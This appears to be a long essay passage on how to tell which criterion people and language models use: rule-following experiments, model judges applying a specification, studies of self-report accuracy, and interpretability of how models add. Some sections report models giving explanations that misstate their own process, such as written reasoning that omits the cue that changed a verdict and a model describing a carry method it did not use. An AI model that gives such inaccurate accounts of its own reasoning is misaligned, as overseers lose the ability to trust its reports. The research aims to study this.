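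In the final experiment, Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 60 runs at each level. Three of the five showed no significant change. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort, and the effect of the text on Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high. People, unlike Claude, had relied more on the text when they had longer to think. The researchers see the general stability as a sign that models apply rules fluently, without needing to work through the steps. With only 60 runs per level, however, the experiment could have missed small changes.

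### What matching averages leave open

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general competence in applying rules, which they describe as some genuine mastery of the concept. They don't require a competent model to agree with people in every respect. Their evidence is that models handle new cases, respond to features that matter and mostly keep doing so when the presentation changes. On many accounts of concepts this is evidence of mastery, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the same criterion as any particular person.

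High correlations are easy to obtain in these experiments, because a quarter of the cases go against both text and purpose and another quarter go against neither. Ana goes only by the text, so she would say that every case that goes against only the text breaks the rule, and that no case that goes against only the purpose does. Over the four kinds of case, her verdicts correlate at 0.93 with the percentages for people who had to wait and at 0.78 with those for people who had to hurry. The researchers calculated their correlations over sixteen separate cases, so their figures are not directly comparable with Ana's, but a correlation of about 0.9 can't show that a model gives any weight to purpose. The separate finding that purpose affected every model's ratings is better evidence that the models do.

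A model could match people's averages perfectly and still use a different criterion from theirs. If two thirds of a group decide as Ana does and one third as Ben does, a model that switched at random between the two criteria in the same proportions would give the same percentages, although each person in the group uses only one. On a seven-point scale, a model could match the averages by always rating Derek slightly above the middle, while everyone in the group gave him a very high or very low rating.

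People's ratings also varied more than the models' in the first experiment, with an average standard deviation per case of 1.16 for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the models, though the difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. This gap remained even though the researchers had chosen each model's temperature to match the spread of people's ratings as closely as possible. Even a complete match would not show that a model's runs resembled different people. Two people who disagree about one case will probably disagree about another, but raising the temperature might only make each of a model's answers less predictable.

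The first experiment allows a more direct test, because each person and each run rated all sixteen cases in a set. A tester could compare how well a model's ratings and other people's ratings predict each person's ratings. She could also check whether a model's runs fall into groups, with some consistently following the text and others the purpose. Nunes and colleagues instead compare averages and spreads, which can show that people and models respond to the same features, but not whether they combine those features in the same way.

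The cases also don't show which feature the models are responding to when they seem to respond to purpose. All four rules serve decent purposes, so a model that condemned whatever it found blameworthy could give much the same verdicts as one that judged by the rule-maker's aims. Flanagan and colleagues' rules with immoral purposes helped to separate these two criteria in people, and would help to do so in models.

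### Three models judging by one specification

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's published specification to three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. The requests were written to force a choice between two values, such as doing as the user asks and giving sound business advice. Each judge labelled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted both "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" as flagging a problem.

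Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%, an average of 72.3%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts the average for chance with the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used for self-consistency. The judges flagged about 40% of responses overall, so two random verdicts at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Kappa is therefore (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

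Claude flagged more responses than the others, but a stricter threshold can't explain most of the disagreement. If Claude and o3 had ranked the responses in the same order and Claude had only been stricter, Claude would have flagged everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of the responses, and the two would have agreed on 87.4%. They actually agreed on 67.5%, so Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of the responses and o3 alone about 10%. Disagreement in both directions suggests either different criteria or random variation, and having each model judge the same responses again would help to distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than errors.

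In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 judged that the response met the specification's requirement of factual accuracy because it contained no false statements. Claude judged that it did not, because it deliberately left out two well-established theories. Both applied the same principle but differed on whether an omission can make a response inaccurate.

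In another case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm worked, and the response gave a simplified example for teaching. Although Claude flagged more responses overall, o3 was stricter here. It classed the response as financial advice and faulted it for lacking a disclaimer, whereas Claude accepted it as educational.

Judges can also disagree when two principles conflict, even if they interpret each one in the same way. The specification requires models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricts dangerous content. If someone asks for information that is useful in research but could cause harm, refusing may violate the first principle and answering may violate the second. Judges could then reach different verdicts because they disagree about which principle matters more.

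A third example may be closer to a conflict between principles than to the difference of interpretation that Zhang and colleagues describe. A user asked a model to rewrite, in slang and emojis, a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model declined. Gemini defended the refusal, citing a principle that lets a model politely resist requests that go against the user's interests. Claude objected to it, citing one that allows models to transform material the user provides. The judges may have understood both principles the same way and disagreed only about which should take priority.

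To find out why judges disagree, a tester could ask them about one principle at a time. If they agree about each principle separately but not about the response as a whole, they probably weigh the principles differently. If they disagree about a single principle, they either read it differently or have different beliefs about the case. The cause affects how the developer should revise the document. Adding an example of a misleading omission might settle the dispute about the curriculum, but to resolve a conflict between good intentions and safety, the developer needs to state which takes priority.

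The researchers also looked for requests where the judges flagged the responses of all five OpenAI models. If very different responses all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable option. By majority vote of the judges, all five responses failed for 1.1% of a random sample of requests and 5.1% of a sample on which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly. These rates depend heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the requests that produced the most disagreement among the models, all five responses failed for 9.7% by majority vote, but for 49.4% when a single judge's objection was enough.

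## Can people and models report the criterion they use?

When two models judge by the same specification and disagree, a developer can ask each one which feature decided its verdict. A tester could also have asked the restaurant's customers. Chen might then have mentioned the exception for assistance animals, which was missing from the tester's candidate set. His answer would have given her a new candidate to test, even before she had any reason to believe it.

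What Chen says about his verdicts is more behaviour, and he may not be using the rule he states, so she can't simply believe him. She can treat the rule as a hypothesis and work out what it predicts. If he excuses only assistance animals, he will condemn the owner of a quiet pet dog. If he lets that owner off, his report was wrong, however sincere he was.

The prediction should concern a new case, because people can find reasons for almost any verdict, including one they never gave. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and were then asked to justify the choice. On some trials the experimenters misled participants into thinking they had chosen the other face, and the participants explained why that one was more attractive.

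The order of the questions also matters. If Chen gives his verdicts first, he may work out his report from them. If he gives the report first, he may then choose verdicts that match it to look consistent. With a language model, the tester can ask for the report and the verdicts in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other.

### What people say influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

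Position could decide these choices because the stockings were otherwise identical. A shopper who says she chooses by the knit may be right when stockings differ, and a tester could check this by putting a coarser pair on the right.

In the same paper, Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows on a more complex judgement. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Each participant rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how much the factors had influenced each rating.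 The researchers measured a factor's actual effect by comparing average ratings with and without it.

A separate group of observers never saw the file. They only answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

| Judgement | Correlation of reports with actual effects | Correlation of reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
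| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants reported accurately what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups did badly on the other judgements, and in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and observers drew on the same common beliefs about what makes someone seem clever or likeable. They therefore proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

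This comparison with an outsider is the most important control in research on self-reports. Without it, the tester can't tell whether an accurate report contains anything she couldn't have learned from a stranger. That may not matter if she only wants to know the criterion. But she will often want to rely on reports about cases she can't check, and a report based on common beliefs will mislead her whenever the person's criterion is unusual.

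In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes in a way that denied people access to them from the start. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They recommended studying the conditions under which people have such access.

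The figures in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each factor. If the five factors are treated as a sample of those that might have mattered, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value between about −0.85 and 0.91. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the spilled coffee affected any particular woman's rating. A woman who said it made no difference to her may have been right, even if it changed the average. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that participants in their studies may often have been right to name some other factor as more important, and that some may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

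### Stated weights and recovered weights

A tester can use regression to estimate how much weight one person gives each cue, then compare those weights with the ones the person claims to use. This avoids relying on group averages. If Fay says that an animal's loudness matters to her three times as much as its size, the estimated weights should be in roughly that ratio.

*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed early studies of this kind. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most of the studies asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers to assess shares from figures such as growth potential. All the studies that allowed a comparison of subjective and objective relative weights found "serious discrepancies" between them.

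Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of these studies had found at least some match. They explained this by saying that clinicians and stockbrokers learn during their training how much each figure should count, and could recite those weights before seeing a case. To test this, they suggested asking experts for their weights in advance, or asking what weights a colleague uses. If a stockbroker's account of a colleague's weights predicted the stockbroker's own judgements as well as his account of his own weights did, the match would not show self-knowledge.

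A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the error may be in the recovered weights rather than the report, especially if the cues are correlated. Regression also usually assumes that people add up weighted cues. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that research in the 1970s and 1980s made this assumption about everyone. In their studies, adding up weighted cues best described only 40% of participants. The others simplified the task, for example by considering only one attribute.

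Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices, between homes to rent in two of the studies and between films in the third. Every option had nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which of three shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several models of decision-making to each person's choices and compared the results with that person's report.

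The correlation between a person's reported and recovered weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Excluding anyone who used a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% reported the right combination, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

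These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 people working in decision science, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Morris and colleagues also made a stricter comparison with outside observers than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant, tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. So the participants can't have relied only on beliefs everyone shares, or only on what their choices revealed.

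Participants may still have relied on something other than observing their own decisions. A woman who has spent years looking for flats may already know that she hates traffic, and could report this without having noticed how she made these choices. Observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age, but that comparison wouldn't detect knowledge that comes from one person's own history. A more direct test would be to ask people how much weight they give each attribute before they choose, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

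The conditions also favoured accurate reports, since the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to be right about influences that are noticeable and plausible, and kitchen quality is both. But they had not expected people to outperform observers, and this is the result that counts against their view.

In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that research had not established any significant role for unconscious influences on decisions. In a reply, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed with them about an "intelligent cognitive unconscious" but warned against concluding that unconscious influences never occur. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that evidence for such influences is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but thought the review understated that evidence. Their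 point about measurement also applies when people are asked which criterion they use, because a person may leave out a cue if the question is too vague or comes too late.

### Asking a classifier for its rule

Researchers can train a model to follow a known rule and then ask it to state the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans did this mainly with GPT-3 in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024). Each input was a string of five words, and the correct label depended on a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Some test inputs were near misses, such as "parisian" where the rule required "paris". The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if it accurately described the model's labels on a wide range of new inputs, including near misses, so an unexpected rule could also count.

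After extra training, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly for each of ten rules, but it failed in all 200 trials to state the rule in its own words. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules. Even when it only had to choose between two possible rules, the version not trained on explanations did better than chance for only about half of the ten rules.

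GPT-3 may not have failed for lack of self-knowledge. The prompts that asked for the rule also contained labelled examples, and an outsider could have worked out the rule from them, so the task required no self-knowledge. GPT-4, which had no special training on the rules and saw only examples in its prompt, did much better. For the three rules it applied best, it gave a correct statement 72% of the time. This is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because GPT-4 could also have worked out the rules from the examples.

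### Reports of trained preferences

Later experiments removed the examples from the prompt. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes and builds on work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which tendency they had acquired, even though nothing in the conversation indicated it. But "risk-seeking" is a broad description, and many different criteria would fit it.

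Plunkett and colleagues asked for something more exact. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options varied in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100 that set how much the character cared about it. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

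They then had each model make 50 new choices for every character and used regression to recover the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The table shows how closely these reports matched the recovered weights.

| Correlation with the weights recovered from the trained model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
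| Reports by the same model before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

We can use these correlations to estimate how often the reported and recovered weights would favour the same option in a new choice. If the attributes vary independently and follow bell-shaped distributions, and the weights average about zero, the expected rate of agreement is 1 − arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This gives about 68% for a correlation of 0.54, 77% for 0.74 and 53% for 0.10, compared with 50% for random guessing. The trained models' reports were therefore useful, but a tester who relied on them would still have made many wrong predictions.

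The untrained model serves as the outsider here. It has general information about what people want from a flat, so its failure shows that such information can't explain the trained model's success. But it is a weaker outsider than the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues, because it wasn't shown Macbeth's choices. Anyone who had seen enough of those choices could have recovered the weights by regression. The experiment shows that a model can report something about its criterion without rereading its choices, but not that it can report more than someone who has studied them.

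Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is encouraging for getting models to explain their ordinary decisions, but these weights were not random, so a model could also have matched them by making a sensible guess about what each character would want. Testing whether a model's reports predict its own choices better than they predict another model's choices would be a useful check.

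Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given a model two separate dispositions, one to choose as he does and one to describe his preferences correctly. The reports would then be reliable only while the two matched, and would become false if later training changed the choices but not the descriptions.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of the answers they would give to imagined questions. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, which was a demanding test because the other models had been trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

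But predicting an answer is different from knowing what determines it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could make such predictions by computing its answer internally and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. A model might correctly predict that it would excuse Derek but be unable to report whether it was going by the notice's wording or by the lack of disturbance. The tester would learn no more from that prediction than from asking for the verdict.

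### Reasons that leave out a cue

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. By changing one cue in the prompt, a developer can test whether this text reports the criterion the model used. Suppose a model excuses Derek, but condemns him when the prompt adds that the restaurant's owner thinks he broke the rule. If its reasoning in the second case discusses only the word "dogs", it has left out the remark that changed the verdict.

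Plunkett and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that written reasoning does not always reflect what guides a model's output. They add that studies of written reasoning typically check whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, whereas they asked about each attribute directly. Nisbett and Wilson used both methods with the people choosing stockings, who did not mention position unprompted and did not admit its influence when asked. A model's report is incomplete if it omits the owner's opinion but the model acknowledges the opinion's effect when asked, and false if the model denies that effect.

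Even when a model's written reasoning mentions the right cue, it still needs comparing with an outsider's guess. Plunkett and colleagues say that studies of written reasoning have not tested whether accurate reasoning draws on a model's knowledge of its own workings or on common sense. If another model sees only the prompt and the verdict and names the owner's opinion as the cue just as often, the first model's reasoning is little evidence that it knows its own workings.

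### How the question changes the gap

How well reports of general values match choices depends heavily on which replies the tester allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 language models, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models stated their preferences by saying which of two values mattered more to them in the abstract, and revealed them by choosing between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

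When models had to pick a side every time, how well their answers to abstract questions matched their choices in dilemmas varied widely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. The researchers then allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers to the abstract questions only, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, though its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. Much of the original gap therefore came from forcing the model to rank values between which it had no firm preference.

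Allowing the same two answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered the correlation, to around zero or below for many models, because they now chose a side so rarely. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model that declines to choose in 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons from which to rank all 16. A low correlation is then weak evidence about whether the model's reports are true. "Depends" may be the most accurate report if the model prioritises privacy in some kinds of case and truthfulness in others. To test that report, someone would have to ask the model what its choice depends on and check whether the answer predicts new choices.

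Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction while it worked through the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A ranking of 16 values is probably too crude to decide most dilemmas, whether or not it is sincere.

Even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that a model knows its own priorities. Developers publish similar lists of values, and models trained on similar material may all rank truthfulness near the top and also act on it. With 24 models, a tester could check this by using each model's stated ranking to predict the choices of the other 23. If the other models' rankings predicted a model's choices as well as its own did, its stated ranking would have given her no information specific to that model.

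## Do internal mechanisms settle what answers leave open?

A tester who can't rely on a model's account of its criterion can try to examine its computation. Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes between the question and the answer, and change any of them to see what happens. This can provide evidence that the answers don't, because quite different processes can give the same answers to every possible question.

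### Different processes with the same answers

Suppose Dana and Eli learn to recognise dogs from the same few animals and go only by size. Dana remembers the size of every dog, and works out the average squared difference between a new animal and the dogs she remembers. Eli remembers only their average size, m, and works out the squared difference from that. If the remembered sizes are e₁ to eₙ and the new animal has size x, then:

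(1/n) × Σ (x − eᵢ)² = (x − m)² + v

Here v is the variance of the remembered sizes, which is the same for every new animal. If Dana's threshold is higher than Eli's by v, they will agree about every animal, real or imagined, so a tester who sees only verdicts can't find out whether someone uses stored examples or a summary of them.

This result depends on how Dana measures similarity. If she compares each animal only with the most similar dog she remembers, and she remembers a chihuahua, she may accept a tiny animal that Eli rejects.

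A similar argument concerns whether people think in mental pictures or in something like sentences. A woman who says how many windows her house has might have counted them in a mental picture or consulted a list of facts. If every picture matches exactly one description, a theorist can take any step that turns one picture into another and define a matching step that turns the first picture's description into the second's. The two processes will then give the same answers. The argument assumes the descriptions leave out nothing the pictures contain, and the matching steps can be as complicated as necessary.

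The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case in 1981. As Millière and Buckner describe it, his machine holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. His argument assumes the database can be as large as necessary. A table of all sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, whereas Ruth can work out the same sums with the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry.

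The usual reply is that response times and the effects of learning are evidence too, as well as verdicts. If Dana compares a new animal with her remembered dogs one at a time, her judgements should get slower as she meets more dogs, but Eli's should not. Correcting one entry in a table of sums changes only that answer, but a pupil who learns from the same correction that she forgot to carry should improve on many other sums.

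Someone defending the rival process can always adjust it to match the behaviour. They could suppose that Dana compares all the dogs at once, or that a table includes delays and planned mistakes. But each addition needs its own justification, and brains and computers have limited storage. Response times, errors and learning therefore narrow the range of possible processes, but not to a single one.

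Errors in long sums show how much answers can narrow down which rule a model is using. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading models made mostly two kinds of mistakes when adding two numbers. They either shifted one number sideways, so that its digits were in the wrong columns, or made a carrying error, in which they carried a 1 when a column added up to only 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

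Smith, who never carries, gets both 9 + 9 and 5 + 5 wrong. Errors that cluster in columns totalling 9 or 10 instead suggest a process that estimates whether to carry and is least reliable near the boundary. The researchers also found that a model's errors of this type largely fit a fixed chance of error on each borderline column, so they accumulate in long sums, as Ruth's slips do.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

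Researchers have traced the computation in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They approximated part of the network with units called features, each of which tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed how features influenced one another as the model completed "36+59=".

Two main pathways ran in parallel to add 36 and 59. In one, which estimated the size of the sum, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which found the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. The last digit and an estimate that is off by less than five are enough to fix any sum, without a separate step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

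To check this account, the researchers reversed the activity of particular features. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the rough-size pathway remained mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, as expected if the pathways are separate. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit pathway. The wrong last digits are harder to explain. The 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but adding 6 to 6 should have given a final 2, not a 1.

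After the model answered 95 in one word, the researchers asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features behind its answer were the same as before, so it had not computed the sum this way. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process. Someone who knew only how schools teach arithmetic would have given the same explanation. The finding applies to sums the model does in one step, since a model that writes out each column may well carry the 1 in its written working.

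The last-digit features were not specific to this sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific papers. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could work out because the journal was founded around 1960. Replacing that feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence against the model using a stored answer to "36+59".

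The account is still a simplification because the features only approximate the network, with an error of about 22% on the researchers' measure. The researchers treat each tracing as a hypothesis that needs testing by intervention.

### Two networks that add by different methods

Other networks add differently, even on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition that starts again after 58, as a clock starts again after 12. In both of their main examples, the network represented each number as a point on a circle. One network then added the two numbers' angles, much as a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. The researchers call this the Clock method.

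The other network used a method called Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, these halfway points lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network could identify the sum by finding which pair of opposite slices the point was in. On a twelve-hour clock, however, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre even though their sums differ.

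Each network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. For one circle, where w sets the spacing of the numbers, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks use several circles with different spacings, which compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

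A tester who saw only the chosen answers could easily miss this difference, but she could detect it from the scores without examining anything else inside the networks. Whether a tester can tell two processes apart from behaviour therefore depends partly on how much of that behaviour she records.

Whether two networks use the same method also depends on how finely we divide processes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share one method at a more abstract level. Groups of neurons (a network's basic computing units) each narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct sum is in every set. Similarly, if a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. On this description, the two networks add in the same way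 and differ only in how they carry out the steps.

An explanation of a mechanism can also leave the original problem unsolved for one of its parts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step of the Pizza method by listing the outputs of the part that carries it out for every possible input. This showed what the part does, but finding out how it does it requires examining the part's internal workings too.

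### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) later found related methods in full-sized language models (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*). They report that some parts of a model mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly work out properties such as whether it is even or odd. Models trained to add without first being trained on text used only the features suited to approximating size, and were less accurate.

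*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it might reach February by moving six places round from August. It might instead reach February by adding 6 to 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 into a month.

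To separate them, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. (It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit.) Questions with the same answer could also produce different numbers, such as 3 or 15 for March, depending on the sum. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so the model was not simply moving round the circle at that stage. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February.

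The same 28 neurons did much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Groups of them tracked the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that calling this a single mechanism is misleading, because several parts interact to produce the answer. That description of the parts seems right, but it is no reason to deny that the model adds, since Ruth also adds by combining a memorised table of digits with a procedure for carrying.

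Inspection sometimes finds signs of school arithmetic inside a model. In models adding several numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that internal states formed a region for each digit of the answer, and that layers within each region matched the number carried into the column. Errors were common in the zones between regions, which fits the borderline errors in *AI-rithmetic*. But an observer may be able to read the carry from a model's internal state even if the model does not use it. Millière and Buckner explain that a stronger test is to remove the information and see whether performance gets worse. For example, when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model, it became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

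### How many explanations fit one network?

Even intervention may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough for an almost complete search for explanations. One network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, and learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was present. In the restaurant example, the equivalent rule would be to condemn a visit if there was a dog or a disturbance, but not both.

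A program could apply that rule by checking that there was a dog or a disturbance, and then that there weren't both. It could also check for a dog without a disturbance, and then for a disturbance without a dog. These two methods have different intermediate steps, so the researchers asked which steps the network was using.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of a network that can perform the task on their own. They found 85 that worked perfectly and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

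The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons in each layer rose from two to five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. For some purposes, an explanation only has to let researchers predict and change what the network does, and more than one explanation can do that. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. Researchers could also adopt stricter standards, such as having to account for the whole network and justify anything they leave out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments.

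The counts also mix stronger and weaker evidence. A part that can do the job alone may be a spare that the full network doesn't rely on. The 159 matches are stronger evidence against a unique explanation, because the researchers tested those by intervening in the network.

The task also had only four kinds of input, whereas an account of how a model adds has to fit thousands of sums, so fewer accounts should fit them all. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers.

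*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Circuits made of large components were much the same across examples of a task but overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions early work that described a network as a machine moving between a limited number of states.

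In my view, the existence of several explanations casts more doubt on claims about a network's procedure than on claims about its criterion. In every explanation of the small network, it answers "yes" when exactly one input is present, but the steps in between differ. The researchers know all of the network's weights, so the open question is which simplified description to prefer.

### What a mechanism adds

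A system's internal mechanism can show whether it uses a rule or a lookup table when its answers can't. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this mainly from a model's answers. They asked Llama 3 70B for the word that matched a description, and included in the prompt an example that paired the same description with a meaningless label. With no other examples, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the right word instead. So it wasn't just copying from the prompt, but it could still have been relying on pairs of descriptions and words from its training text.

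Feucht and colleagues' questions about months used twelve months and intervals of one to 24 months, which gives only 288 questions. A model could easily store 288 answers, so correct answers alone would not show that it had computed them. The experiments in which Feucht and colleagues copied internal states do give evidence that the model had computed a sum.

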